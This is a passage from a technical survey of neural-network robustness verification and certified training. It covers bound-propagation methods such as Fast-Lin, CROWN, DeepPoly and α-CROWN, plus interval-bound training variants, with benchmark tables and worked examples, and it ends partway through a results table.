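| 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0251 | 0.0339 | 0.0708 | 0.1291 |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 0.0124 | 0.0243 | 0.0717 | 0.1484 |
| 4 | 0.0082 | 0.0026 | too slow | 0.0793 | 0.1303 |

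Between two and four layers, the attack distances change little, but Fast-Lin's bound falls to about a quarter of its value, so the attack distance rises from roughly 4 times the bound to 16 times. For CIFAR-10 networks with five to seven layers, the attack distance is between 14 and 21 times the bound.

The bounds get worse because the errors compound from layer to layer. If a neuron's range is from $-s$ to $s$, the two lines are $s/2$ apart, so doubling the range doubles the error. This error widens the ranges in the next layer, so more neurons there appear unstable. Fast-Lip's bounds worsen more than Fast-Lin's because Fast-Lip assumes each unstable neuron can be on or off, whichever makes each derivative largest.

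The bounds depend on the network's weights as well as its depth. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attack, raised Fast-Lin's average bound on the three-layer network from 0.022 to 0.173, while test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. Defensive distillation, an older defence, raised the bound only to 0.038.

Fast-Lin's main advantage is speed. The times below are averages per image on a single processor core, for the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

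| MNIST network | Fast-Lin | Linear programming | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons each | 3 ms | 1.9 s | 38 s |
| 3 layers, 20 neurons each | 6 ms | 7.2 s | 11.6 hours |
| 2 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 0.16 s | 20.8 s | not feasible |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons each | 1.1 s | 52.7 s | not feasible |

On the two larger networks, the linear program was solved only for the margin, using Fast-Lin's ranges for the hidden neurons. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the constraint on the input is quadratic, which slowed the solver further, and Fast-Lin was about 1,500 times faster on the two-layer network with 1,024 neurons. On the largest network, which had more than 10,000 neurons, Fast-Lin took 37 seconds per image.

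Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with Fast-Lin and AI2 on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, at radii from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepZ proved as many properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was slower and much less precise than both.

DeepZ also verified convolutional networks and residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Singh and colleagues ran their largest tests on networks trained with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to certify. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset.

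| Network | Hidden units | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Properties proved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The 88,500 units are far more than the 10,000 or so in Fast-Lin's largest test, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Weng and colleagues ran their largest tests on ordinarily trained networks, where the bounds were already very small. On CIFAR-10, half of the properties remained unproved even after training for certification, at a radius about one seventeenth of that used for MNIST.

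## CROWN and DeepPoly, 2018 to 2021

Fast-Lin and DeepZ enclose an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle and cannot be improved, but the lower line can have a different slope. Two groups dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel within a few months of each other. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Several of Fast-Lin's developers worked on CROWN, and most of the DeepZ team worked on DeepPoly.

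### A separate slope for the lower line

For an unstable neuron whose input $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$, both methods use

$$\alpha\,t \ \le\ \max(0, t)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Wong and Kolter had already shown that every $\alpha$ in this range is valid, and then fixed $\alpha$ at $u/(u-l)$. CROWN and DeepPoly set the slope $\alpha$ to either 0, which makes the line match the ReLU exactly for negative inputs, or 1, which makes it match for positive ones.

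CROWN and DeepPoly both choose the slope of the lower line that leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line. The area is $u(u-l)/2$ for slope 0 and $-l(u-l)/2$ for slope 1, so they choose slope 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 if it extends further below. For the range from −1 to 3, the area is 6 with slope 0 and 2 with slope 1, compared with 3 for the parallelogram of Fast-Lin and DeepZ. The better slope always gives a smaller area than the parallelogram except when $u = -l$. All three areas are then equal, and DeepPoly takes slope 0 while CROWN takes slope 1.

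A network with one input $x$ and margin $1 + \max(0, x)$ shows why the slope matters. The margin is never below 1, so the network is robust at every radius around $x = 0$. At radius $\epsilon$, the neuron's input ranges from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and the enclosures give these bounds.

| Enclosure | Lower bound on the margin | Certified radii |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | $1 - \epsilon/2$ | below 2 |
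| Lower line with slope 0 (DeepPoly) | $1$ | all |
| Lower line with slope 1 (CROWN) | $1 - \epsilon$ | below 1 |
| Box | $1$ | all |

CROWN and DeepPoly differ here only because of the tie, which is unlikely to occur exactly in a trained network. No domain is best on every network. In the last row, the plain box does as well as DeepPoly, and around $x = 1$ it does better. The same network is still robust at every radius there, but once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1, both area rules choose slope 1 and the bound becomes $2 - \epsilon$. They therefore certify only radii below 2, while the box still certifies every radius. On the two-neuron example, the box certifies only $1/4$, while CROWN and DeepPoly certify $1/3$. This matches Fast-Lin because both weights are negative and only the upper lines affect the bound.

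### Backward substitution

DeepPoly treats the input and the output of each ReLU as separate variables and numbers all variables in the order in which the network computes them. For each variable $x_i$ it stores

- one lower constraint, $x_i \ge a_i^{\le}$, where $a_i^{\le}$ is a linear expression in earlier variables,
- one upper constraint, $x_i \le a_i^{\ge}$, of the same form,
- an interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$ that contains every value the two constraints allow.

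General polyhedra can have any number of constraints, which made them too slow for AI2. Keeping both of the triangle's lower edges would cause the same problem, because a sum of $p$ ReLU outputs with positive weights would have $2^p$ possible lower constraints.

DeepPoly computes the output interval from the linear constraints rather than from the ReLU itself. If the lower line has slope 1, DeepPoly records $l$ as the lowest output, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A lower bound of 0 would be correct for the network, but the constraints would then allow values outside the interval, and the rest of the analysis assumes they don't.

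To find the range of a neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, DeepPoly does not simply add up their intervals. It replaces each variable in the sum by its constraint, then does the same with the variables that appear in the result, until only numbers remain. For a lower bound, one round of substitution turns $v + \sum_j w_j x_j$ into

$$v + \sum_j \left( \max(0, w_j)\, a_j^{\le} + \min(0, w_j)\, a_j^{\ge} \right).$$

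As in Fast-Lin, the sign of each weight decides which constraint applies. The upper bound swaps the two.

CROWN performs the same calculation with matrices. As in Fast-Lin, $A^{(k-1)} = A^{(k)} W^{(k)} D^{(k-1)}$, but the diagonal entry for an unstable neuron $r$ now depends on the sign of the weight that reaches it:

$$D^{(k-1)}_{rr} = \begin{cases} \alpha_r & \text{if } (A^{(k)} W^{(k)})_r \ge 0, \\[4pt] \dfrac{u_r}{u_r - l_r} & \text{if } (A^{(k)} W^{(k)})_r < 0. \end{cases}$$

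The constant terms have the same form as in Fast-Lin because the lower bounding line still passes through the origin. CROWN applies the dual norm at the input, so it handles $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls directly, while DeepPoly starts from an interval for each input.

Different slopes require more computation because CROWN has to compute the matrix products for its upper and lower bounds separately, whereas Fast-Lin's bounds share them. To bound one neuron in layer $k$, the method multiplies a row of coefficients by about $k$ matrices, which takes on the order of $kn^2$ operations if each layer has $n$ neurons. Bounding all $n$ neurons in the layer takes about $kn^3$, and summing over the layers gives $O(m^2 n^3)$ for a network with $m$ layers. Running the network on a single input takes only about $mn^2$ operations. A user of DeepPoly can save time by stopping the substitution at an earlier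 layer and inserting the intervals there, but this makes the bounds looser.

### The DeepPoly network worked through

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its first hidden layer is the same as in the two-neuron example. They aim to prove that output $x_{11}$ is always larger than output $x_{12}$.

| Variable | Definition | Lower constraint | Upper constraint | Interval |
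|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | exact | exact | −2 to 2 |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | exact | exact | −2 to 2 |
| $x_5$ | $\max(0, x_3)$ | $0$ | $x_3/2 + 1$ | 0 to 2 |
| $x_6$ | $\max(0, x_4)$ | $0$ | $x_4/2 + 1$ | 0 to 2 |
| $x_7$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | exact | exact | 0 to 3 |
| $x_8$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | exact | exact | −2 to 2 |
| $x_9$ | $\max(0, x_7)$ | $x_7$ | $x_7$ | 0 to 3 |
| $x_{10}$ | $\max(0, x_8)$ | $0$ | $x_8/2 + 1$ | 0 to 2 |
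| $x_{11}$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | exact | exact | 1 to 5.5 |
| $x_{12}$ | $x_{10}$ | exact | exact | 0 to 2 |

Adding the intervals of $x_5$ and $x_6$ would give $x_7$ an upper limit of 4. Substitution gives

$$x_7 = x_5 + x_6 \ \le\ \frac{x_3}{2} + \frac{x_4}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \ \le\ 3.$$

The true maximum is 2. The lower limit of $x_7$ is 0, so the neuron computing $x_9$ is on and DeepPoly treats it exactly.

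The output intervals overlap. Subtracting the highest $x_{12}$ from the lowest $x_{11}$ gives $1 - 2 = -1$, which proves nothing. DeepPoly therefore defines a new variable for the margin and substitutes backwards from there:

$$x_{11} - x_{12} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1 - x_{10} = x_9 + 1 \ \ge\ 1.$$

The uncertain term $x_{10}$ cancels, and the bound is exact, since the margin is 1 at the input $(0,0)$.

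Parallel lines would also prove the property, but with a weaker bound. They give $x_7 \ge x_3/2 + x_4/2 = x_1 \ge -1$, so the neuron computing $x_9$ appears unstable and the bound on the margin falls to $1/4$. CROWN chooses slope 1 in a tie, which gives $x_7 \ge -2$ and a final bound of −1, so the proof fails.

### Gains over Fast-Lin and DeepZ

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on the networks that Weng and colleagues had used for Fast-Lin, with the same 100 random images and random target classes. The table shows average $\ell_\infty$ distances, and the layer counts include the output layer.

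| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 25% | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 26% | 0.022 |

CROWN's gain over Fast-Lin grows with depth, as one would expect if tighter ranges in one layer lead to tighter lines in the next. The gain was between 8% and 28% across all networks, norms and choices of target, which is modest compared with the remaining gap between the certified bound and the attack distance. On the four-layer MNIST network, the attack distance was 16 times the bound from Fast-Lin and 13 times the bound from CROWN. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin on that network and the seven-layer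 one. On the seven-layer network, it took about 17 seconds per image in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

Singh and colleagues fixed the radius in advance and counted how many of the correctly classified images among the first 100 in each test set could be proved robust. On fully connected networks, DeepPoly proved robustness for far more images than DeepZ did.

| Network | Hidden units | $\ell_\infty$ radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
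|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly's gains look larger than CROWN's partly because of how they were measured. If many images have certified radii just below the chosen radius, a small increase in their certified radii produces many more proofs. DeepPoly was also up to seven times faster than DeepZ on these networks. On two of the MNIST networks, the team counted the neurons that each verifier had to treat as unstable, and DeepPoly had fewer at every radius.

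Convolutional networks trained with DiffAI gave a different picture.

| Network | Hidden units | $\ell_\infty$ radius | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Time, DeepZ | Time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
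| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

On convolutional networks, DeepPoly was three to ten times slower than DeepZ, because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others and DeepZ takes better advantage of the resulting zeros. DeepZ also proved robustness slightly more often on the MNIST network with 34,688 units at radius 0.2, and on a smaller MNIST network trained with DiffAI at radii up to 0.1, although the paper describes DeepPoly as always more precise than its competitors. On the smaller network at radius 0.12, DeepPoly proved robustness in 70% of cases and DeepZ in 53%.

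The area rule can also do worse than parallel lines. On the one-input network used earlier to show that Fast-Lin's proofs can fail at a smaller radius, the margin is

$$m(x) = 0.28 + \max(0,\ x - 1) - \tfrac{1}{4}x,$$

and parallel lines prove it positive at radius 2 around zero. The unstable neuron's input then ranges from −3 to 1, so the area rule chooses slope 0. This leaves the term $-x/4$ uncompensated and gives a bound of −0.22, so DeepPoly and CROWN fail to prove the network robust.

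CROWN and DeepPoly also handle smooth activation functions such as tanh, which they enclose between lines that touch or cut the curve. Their advantage over zonotopes can be very large for these functions. On a tanh network for MNIST at radius 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% of the properties, while the zonotope-based DeepZ proved 1%.

### Rotated images

DeepPoly also produced the first proof that a network withstands rotations with linear interpolation, which computes each pixel of the rotated image as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original. Singh and colleagues proved this for an image of a 3 on the MNIST network with 610 hidden units, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.001 before any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees.

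DeepPoly needs an interval for each pixel, so the team first ran interval arithmetic on the rotation program. A single set of intervals for all angles is far too loose, since it includes many images that no rotation produces. They divided the 110 degrees into 220 batches of half a degree each. For each batch, they computed pixel intervals for 300 smaller ranges of angle, enclosed the results in one box, and ran DeepPoly on that box.

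| Batches | Angle ranges per batch | Total time | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 6 min | no |
| 220 | 300 | 8 min | yes |

The second row fails even though its box is nearly the smallest possible, because no box can describe a large set of rotated digits well. The third fails because interval arithmetic is too imprecise even over half a degree. The proof covers one image on a small network, and like AI2's brightening proofs it gives no information about $r_0$ beyond the 0.001 allowed for each pixel.

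### General networks and GPUs

The early verifiers needed new derivations and new code for each kind of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this work with auto_LiRPA, a software library that derives CROWN's bounds much as machine learning software derives gradients. The library represents the network as a graph of operations and passes coefficients backward from the output. It handles each operation only after it has handled every later operation that uses the result. If several later operations use the same result, as in a residual network, it adds their coefficients together.

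As in Wong and Kolter's method, computing the ranges of the hidden neurons takes most of CROWN's time. The library can instead find these ranges with interval arithmetic, or with linear bounds that it carries forwards, and use the backward pass only for the output. Xu and colleagues applied the version with forward linear bounds to a Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, that classified the sentiment of sentences with 82% accuracy. Although the network had no special training, they could prove that 65% of the test sentences were correctly classified and would remain so if any one word were replaced with a listed synonym. For up to six replaced words, the figure was 39%. Interval arithmetic alone proved 0.6%. On an LSTM, another common type of language network, the linear bounds proved nothing unless the network had been trained for verification.

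Backward substitution is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do in parallel. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, by Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for this hardware that also skips many of the zeros in convolutional layers. Running on faster hardware does not by itself tighten the bounds, but it greatly reduces the running time. GPUPoly proved robustness for a residual network with 34 layers and a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds, whereas DeepPoly had needed more than five minutes per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 units. The ratio of these times is close to 10,000, though it is only a rough guide because the networks differ.

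### Optimising the slopes

Gradients offer a way to spend the time saved on better bounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, a paper presented at a conference in 2021, treat the lower slopes as variables and adjust them for each query. Researchers now call the method α-CROWN. If $L(x, \alpha)$ is the linear function that the backward pass produces with slopes $\alpha$, the method looks for

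$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\ \ \min_{\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon} L(x, \alpha).$$

The paper has a minimum over $\alpha$, but the tightest lower bound is the maximum. The dual norm gives the inner minimum directly, so the search is only over the slopes.

1. Choose starting slopes with a quick rule, such as CROWN's.
2. Run the backward pass and compute the lower bound on the margin.
3. Compute the gradient of this bound with respect to every slope, and move the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound.
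4. Set any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end of it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the bound is positive, stops improving or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Every step of the gradient search over slopes yields a valid lower bound, because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU. A poor step therefore only wastes time, and the search can stop at any point, whereas ordinary gradient methods give a usable answer only near the end.

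The one-input network on which the area rule failed has a single adjustable slope, $\alpha$. At radius 2 the bound is $0.28 - \alpha - 2\,|\alpha - \tfrac14|$. Gradient ascent from $\alpha = 0$ with a step size of 0.05 gives the following values.

| Slope $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the margin | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

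The fifth step completes the proof. The slope $1/4$ also works at radius 1.5, where Fast-Lin failed because it had to use $1/6$.

Salman and colleagues had shown that when the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle linear program. α-CROWN can do better than a linear program built from the initial ranges, because the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges of later neurons. Optimising the slopes therefore narrows those ranges, and with them the triangles, while it improves the final bound. A linear program has to treat the ranges as constants, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the linear program gave a much tighter bound than α-CROWN did before optimisation, but the optimised bound soon became the tighter of the two. Solving a new linear program with the improved ranges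 tightened the bound slightly further. The GPU optimisation was also 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

They used these bounds inside branch and bound, the search that splits unstable neurons into on and off cases. On CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, they compared this method with BaBSR, which solves a linear program for every case. Each query was limited to one hour, one processor core and one GPU. The table gives average times in seconds and separates the effect of the optimisation from that of handling many cases at once.

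| Network | BaBSR | Many cases at once, slopes not optimised | One case at a time, slopes optimised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,172 ReLUs, easy queries | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| 6,244 ReLUs | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| 3,756 ReLUs, more layers | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Without optimised slopes, the bounds were so loose that the extra splitting made the search slower than with linear programs, even on a GPU. β-CROWN later extended the optimisation to include the constraints that splitting adds.

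α-CROWN does not improve the certified radius of $1/3$ in the two-neuron example, because the lower lines do not enter the bound and the ranges of $a$ and $b$ are already exact. A limit shared by all methods that treat each ReLU separately keeps the radius at this value.

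## Training networks to be certifiable, 2018 to 2026

CROWN, DeepPoly and α-CROWN look for better bounds on a given network. Another approach is to train the network so that simple bounds work well. Ordinary training lowers a loss at the training images, and that loss doesn't depend on how neurons behave elsewhere in the ball around each image. It therefore does nothing to discourage neurons whose large weights cancel at the image or whose input is close to zero. These neurons become unstable at a small radius, and the resulting errors compound from layer to layer. Adversarial training adds only single points from the ball. In Tjeng and colleagues' tests, it left more than four times as many unstable neurons as certified training did on the same architecture.

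### A bound as the training loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the margins. If $m_j(x)$ is the margin of the correct class over rival $j$, the loss is

$$\ell(x) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j(x)}\Big),$$

which falls whenever a margin rises. Suppose that a verifier has proved a lower bound $\underline{m}_j$ on each margin over the ball. Then

$$\max_{\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x) \ \le\ \ln\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

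Training on the right-hand side raises the bounds themselves. Once they are all positive, the verifier has certified the image at radius $\epsilon$.

Wong and Kolter trained networks in this way with their dual bound. In 2018, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev, all from the AI2 team, did the same with abstract domains in DiffAI. Their abstract transformers consist of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so standard machine learning software can differentiate the final bound with respect to every weight. DiffAI analyses the ball around each training image much as AI2 does, computes the loss from the final shape and adjusts the weights. It offered boxes, zonotopes and a hybrid now known as hBox, which handles the weight matrices exactly, as a zonotope does, but encloses the output of each unstable ReLU in the plain interval from 0 to $u$.

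### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that boxes alone could beat the more precise methods if the training was gradual enough. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, stores a centre $\mu$ and a half-width $r$ for every neuron. A layer of weights changes them to

$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\,r_{k-1},$$

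where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU simply applies to both ends of the interval. One training step works as follows.

1. Set the centre to the image and the half-width of every pixel to $\epsilon$.
2. Carry the intervals through the network.
3. Build the worst-case score vector $\hat z$, in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every rival has its highest.
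4. Compute the mixed loss from $\hat z$ and the ordinary scores $z$:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\hat z).$$

5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers $L$.

Like Fast-Lin, Gowal and colleagues subtract the rival's last-layer weights from those of the correct class before bounding the margin.

At the start of training, $\kappa$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0, so the loss is the ordinary one. During training, $\kappa$ falls to $1/2$ and $\epsilon$ rises to its target, which may be larger than the radius used in testing. Gowal and colleagues found that $\epsilon$ had to increase gradually. A likely reason is that an untrained network's boxes are so wide at the full radius that the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink all the weights, which leaves the network unable to tell the classes apart.

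The two-neuron example shows what the box loss does to a network. Let the weight on $x_2$ be adjustable, so that

$$a = x_1 + w x_2, \qquad b = x_1 - w x_2,$$

with $w = 1$ at first. At radius 0.2 the rival's score is at most 0.8 according to the box, so the worst-case score vector is $(1, 0.8)$ and its loss is 0.598. The ordinary scores at the centre are $(1, 0)$, with a loss of 0.313, so the mixed loss with $\kappa = 1/2$ is 0.456. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the box certifies the radius

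$$\frac{1}{2(1 + w)}.$$

Lowering $w$ to 0 therefore raises the certified bound from $1/4$ to $1/2$. The true $r_0$ is $1/2$ for every such $w$, so the whole improvement comes from making the network easier to analyse. Halving all the hidden weights would double both the certified bound and $r_0$. Both kinds of change lower the box loss.

IBP is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's later method. Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

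They obtained these figures with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image, using a linear program when the solver ran out of time. Boxes alone certified almost as many images, 91.79% and 31.56%. Box bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, so training had changed the weights until these bounds were nearly exact. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where boxes certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

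### Tighter bounds, worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations trained worse networks, even though they exaggerate the worst case less. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness separately, on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

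| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with box ranges for hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

These results are for convolutional networks. On one fully connected network, trained on pictures of clothing, CROWN with box ranges did better than the box (41.1% against 40.4%), but no tighter relaxation did better consistently.

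hBox is provably at least as tight as the box on every network, so the best weights for the box would certify at least as many images with hBox. The problem must be that gradient descent doesn't find weights that good. Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons: with some relaxations the loss jumps as the weights change, and with others it is too sensitive to small changes in them.

A network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and one adjustable weight $w$ shows both problems. Its output is $1 + \max(0,\ x + w)$, and the true minimum is 1 for every $w$ between −1 and 1. The relaxations give these lower bounds.

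| Relaxation | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Box | $1$ |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | $(1 + w^2)/2$ |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | $1$ if $w \le 0$, and $w$ if $w > 0$ |

CROWN's area rule switches the slope of the lower line at $w = 0$, so a training step from $w = -0.01$ to $w = 0.01$ lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01. The gradient before the step does not reflect this drop. hBox has similar jumps where a neuron changes between stable and unstable.

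DeepZ's bound is continuous but curved. The curvature becomes much more complicated in deeper networks because the slope $u/(u-l)$ is a ratio that depends on earlier weights. If all the first-layer weights move along a line, box bounds are piecewise linear functions of the distance moved, while DeepZ's bounds are ratios of polynomials. With just two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the upper limit on the degree of these polynomials is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

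The comparison of five relaxations is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations individually, but none of the modified versions beat the box relaxation. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, made it looser.

### Smoothing the loss

A more direct test keeps the relaxation and changes only the shape of the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the weights $\theta$ with its average over random nearby weights:

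$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta + \sigma e)\right],$$

where the entries of $e$ are independent standard normal variables. They proved that, for losses that don't grow too fast, this average has no jumps and is infinitely differentiable. The choice of $\sigma$ matters, since too little smoothing leaves the bad local minima in place and too much removes the good ones.

Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so two methods, PGPE and RGS, approximate it. PGPE evaluates the loss at pairs of points $\theta + \sigma e$ and $\theta - \sigma e$ and estimates the gradient from the differences. It doesn't differentiate the bound, so it works even with α-CROWN's optimised slopes. RGS averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted points and is up to 40 times faster. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.1 for a small convolutional network, always measured with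 the same complete verifier.

| Relaxation in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN with box ranges | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, methods with tighter bounds rank higher. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss causes much of the problem, but smoothing did not help everywhere. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DeepPoly with PGPE certified 22.19%, less than the 22.97% it certified without smoothing and the 25.72% from plain box training. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger constraint that loose bounds put on the weights.

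At small radii the gains carried over to medium-sized networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million weights, DeepPoly with RGS reached a certified accuracy of 59.34% at radius 2/255, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, one of the best box-based methods. The usual benchmark network, CNN7, has seven layers and about 17 million weights. DeepPoly's bounds take too much computation to train it, so box-based methods still give the best results on it.

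### Mixing attacks with boxes

Training only on box bounds constrains the weights so strongly that accuracy on unaltered images falls. The true worst-case loss is at least the loss at an attack's output and at most the box loss, so the most successful methods aim for a loss between the two. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls a loss expressive if it rises continuously, without ever decreasing, from the attack loss to the box loss as a parameter $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

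MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average of the two losses. For each batch of images, it proceeds as follows.

1. Search for a bad input in the ball with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a point in the ball, repeat

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + s\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))\big),$$

where $s$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value. Call the result $x_{\text{adv}}$.

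2. Compute the worst-case score vector $\hat z$ for the whole ball with boxes.
3. Update the weights with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[(1 - \alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat z)\right].$$

In practice, an optimiser such as Adam rescales this gradient before applying it. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.2, suppose the attack finds $(0.2, 0)$. The rival's score at that point is 0.4 for every $w$, so the attack loss has no gradient in $w$. The box loss has a gradient of 0.18. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\eta = 1$, one plain gradient update lowers $w$ from 1 to 0.91 and raises the radius that the box certifies from 0.25 to 0.262.

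SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), computes box bounds on only a small part of the ball, around the attack's output. With a small box of half the radius, the attack point $(0.2, 0)$ moves to $(0.1, 0)$ so that the box stays inside the ball. Both hidden inputs then range from −0.1 to 0.3, so the rival's score is at most 0.6, between the true maximum of 0.4 and the full box's 0.8. TAPS instead splits the network, passing boxes through the early layers and running an attack on the later ones, starting from the resulting box. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, and MTL-IBP averages the losses.

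None of these losses is a proven upper bound on the worst case. This doesn't affect the validity of the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network without relying on how it was trained.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, extends CC-IBP by also training the new network to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer. AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma's *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with a term that measures the difference between the network's class probabilities on the attacked image and the teacher's on the original. As a result, the network no longer gains from making its margins ever larger.

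### The best results and their price

Melis and colleagues compared the main methods on CNN7, taking many of the figures from *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark with retuned versions of the older methods. Each cell below gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then the certified accuracy. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
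|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
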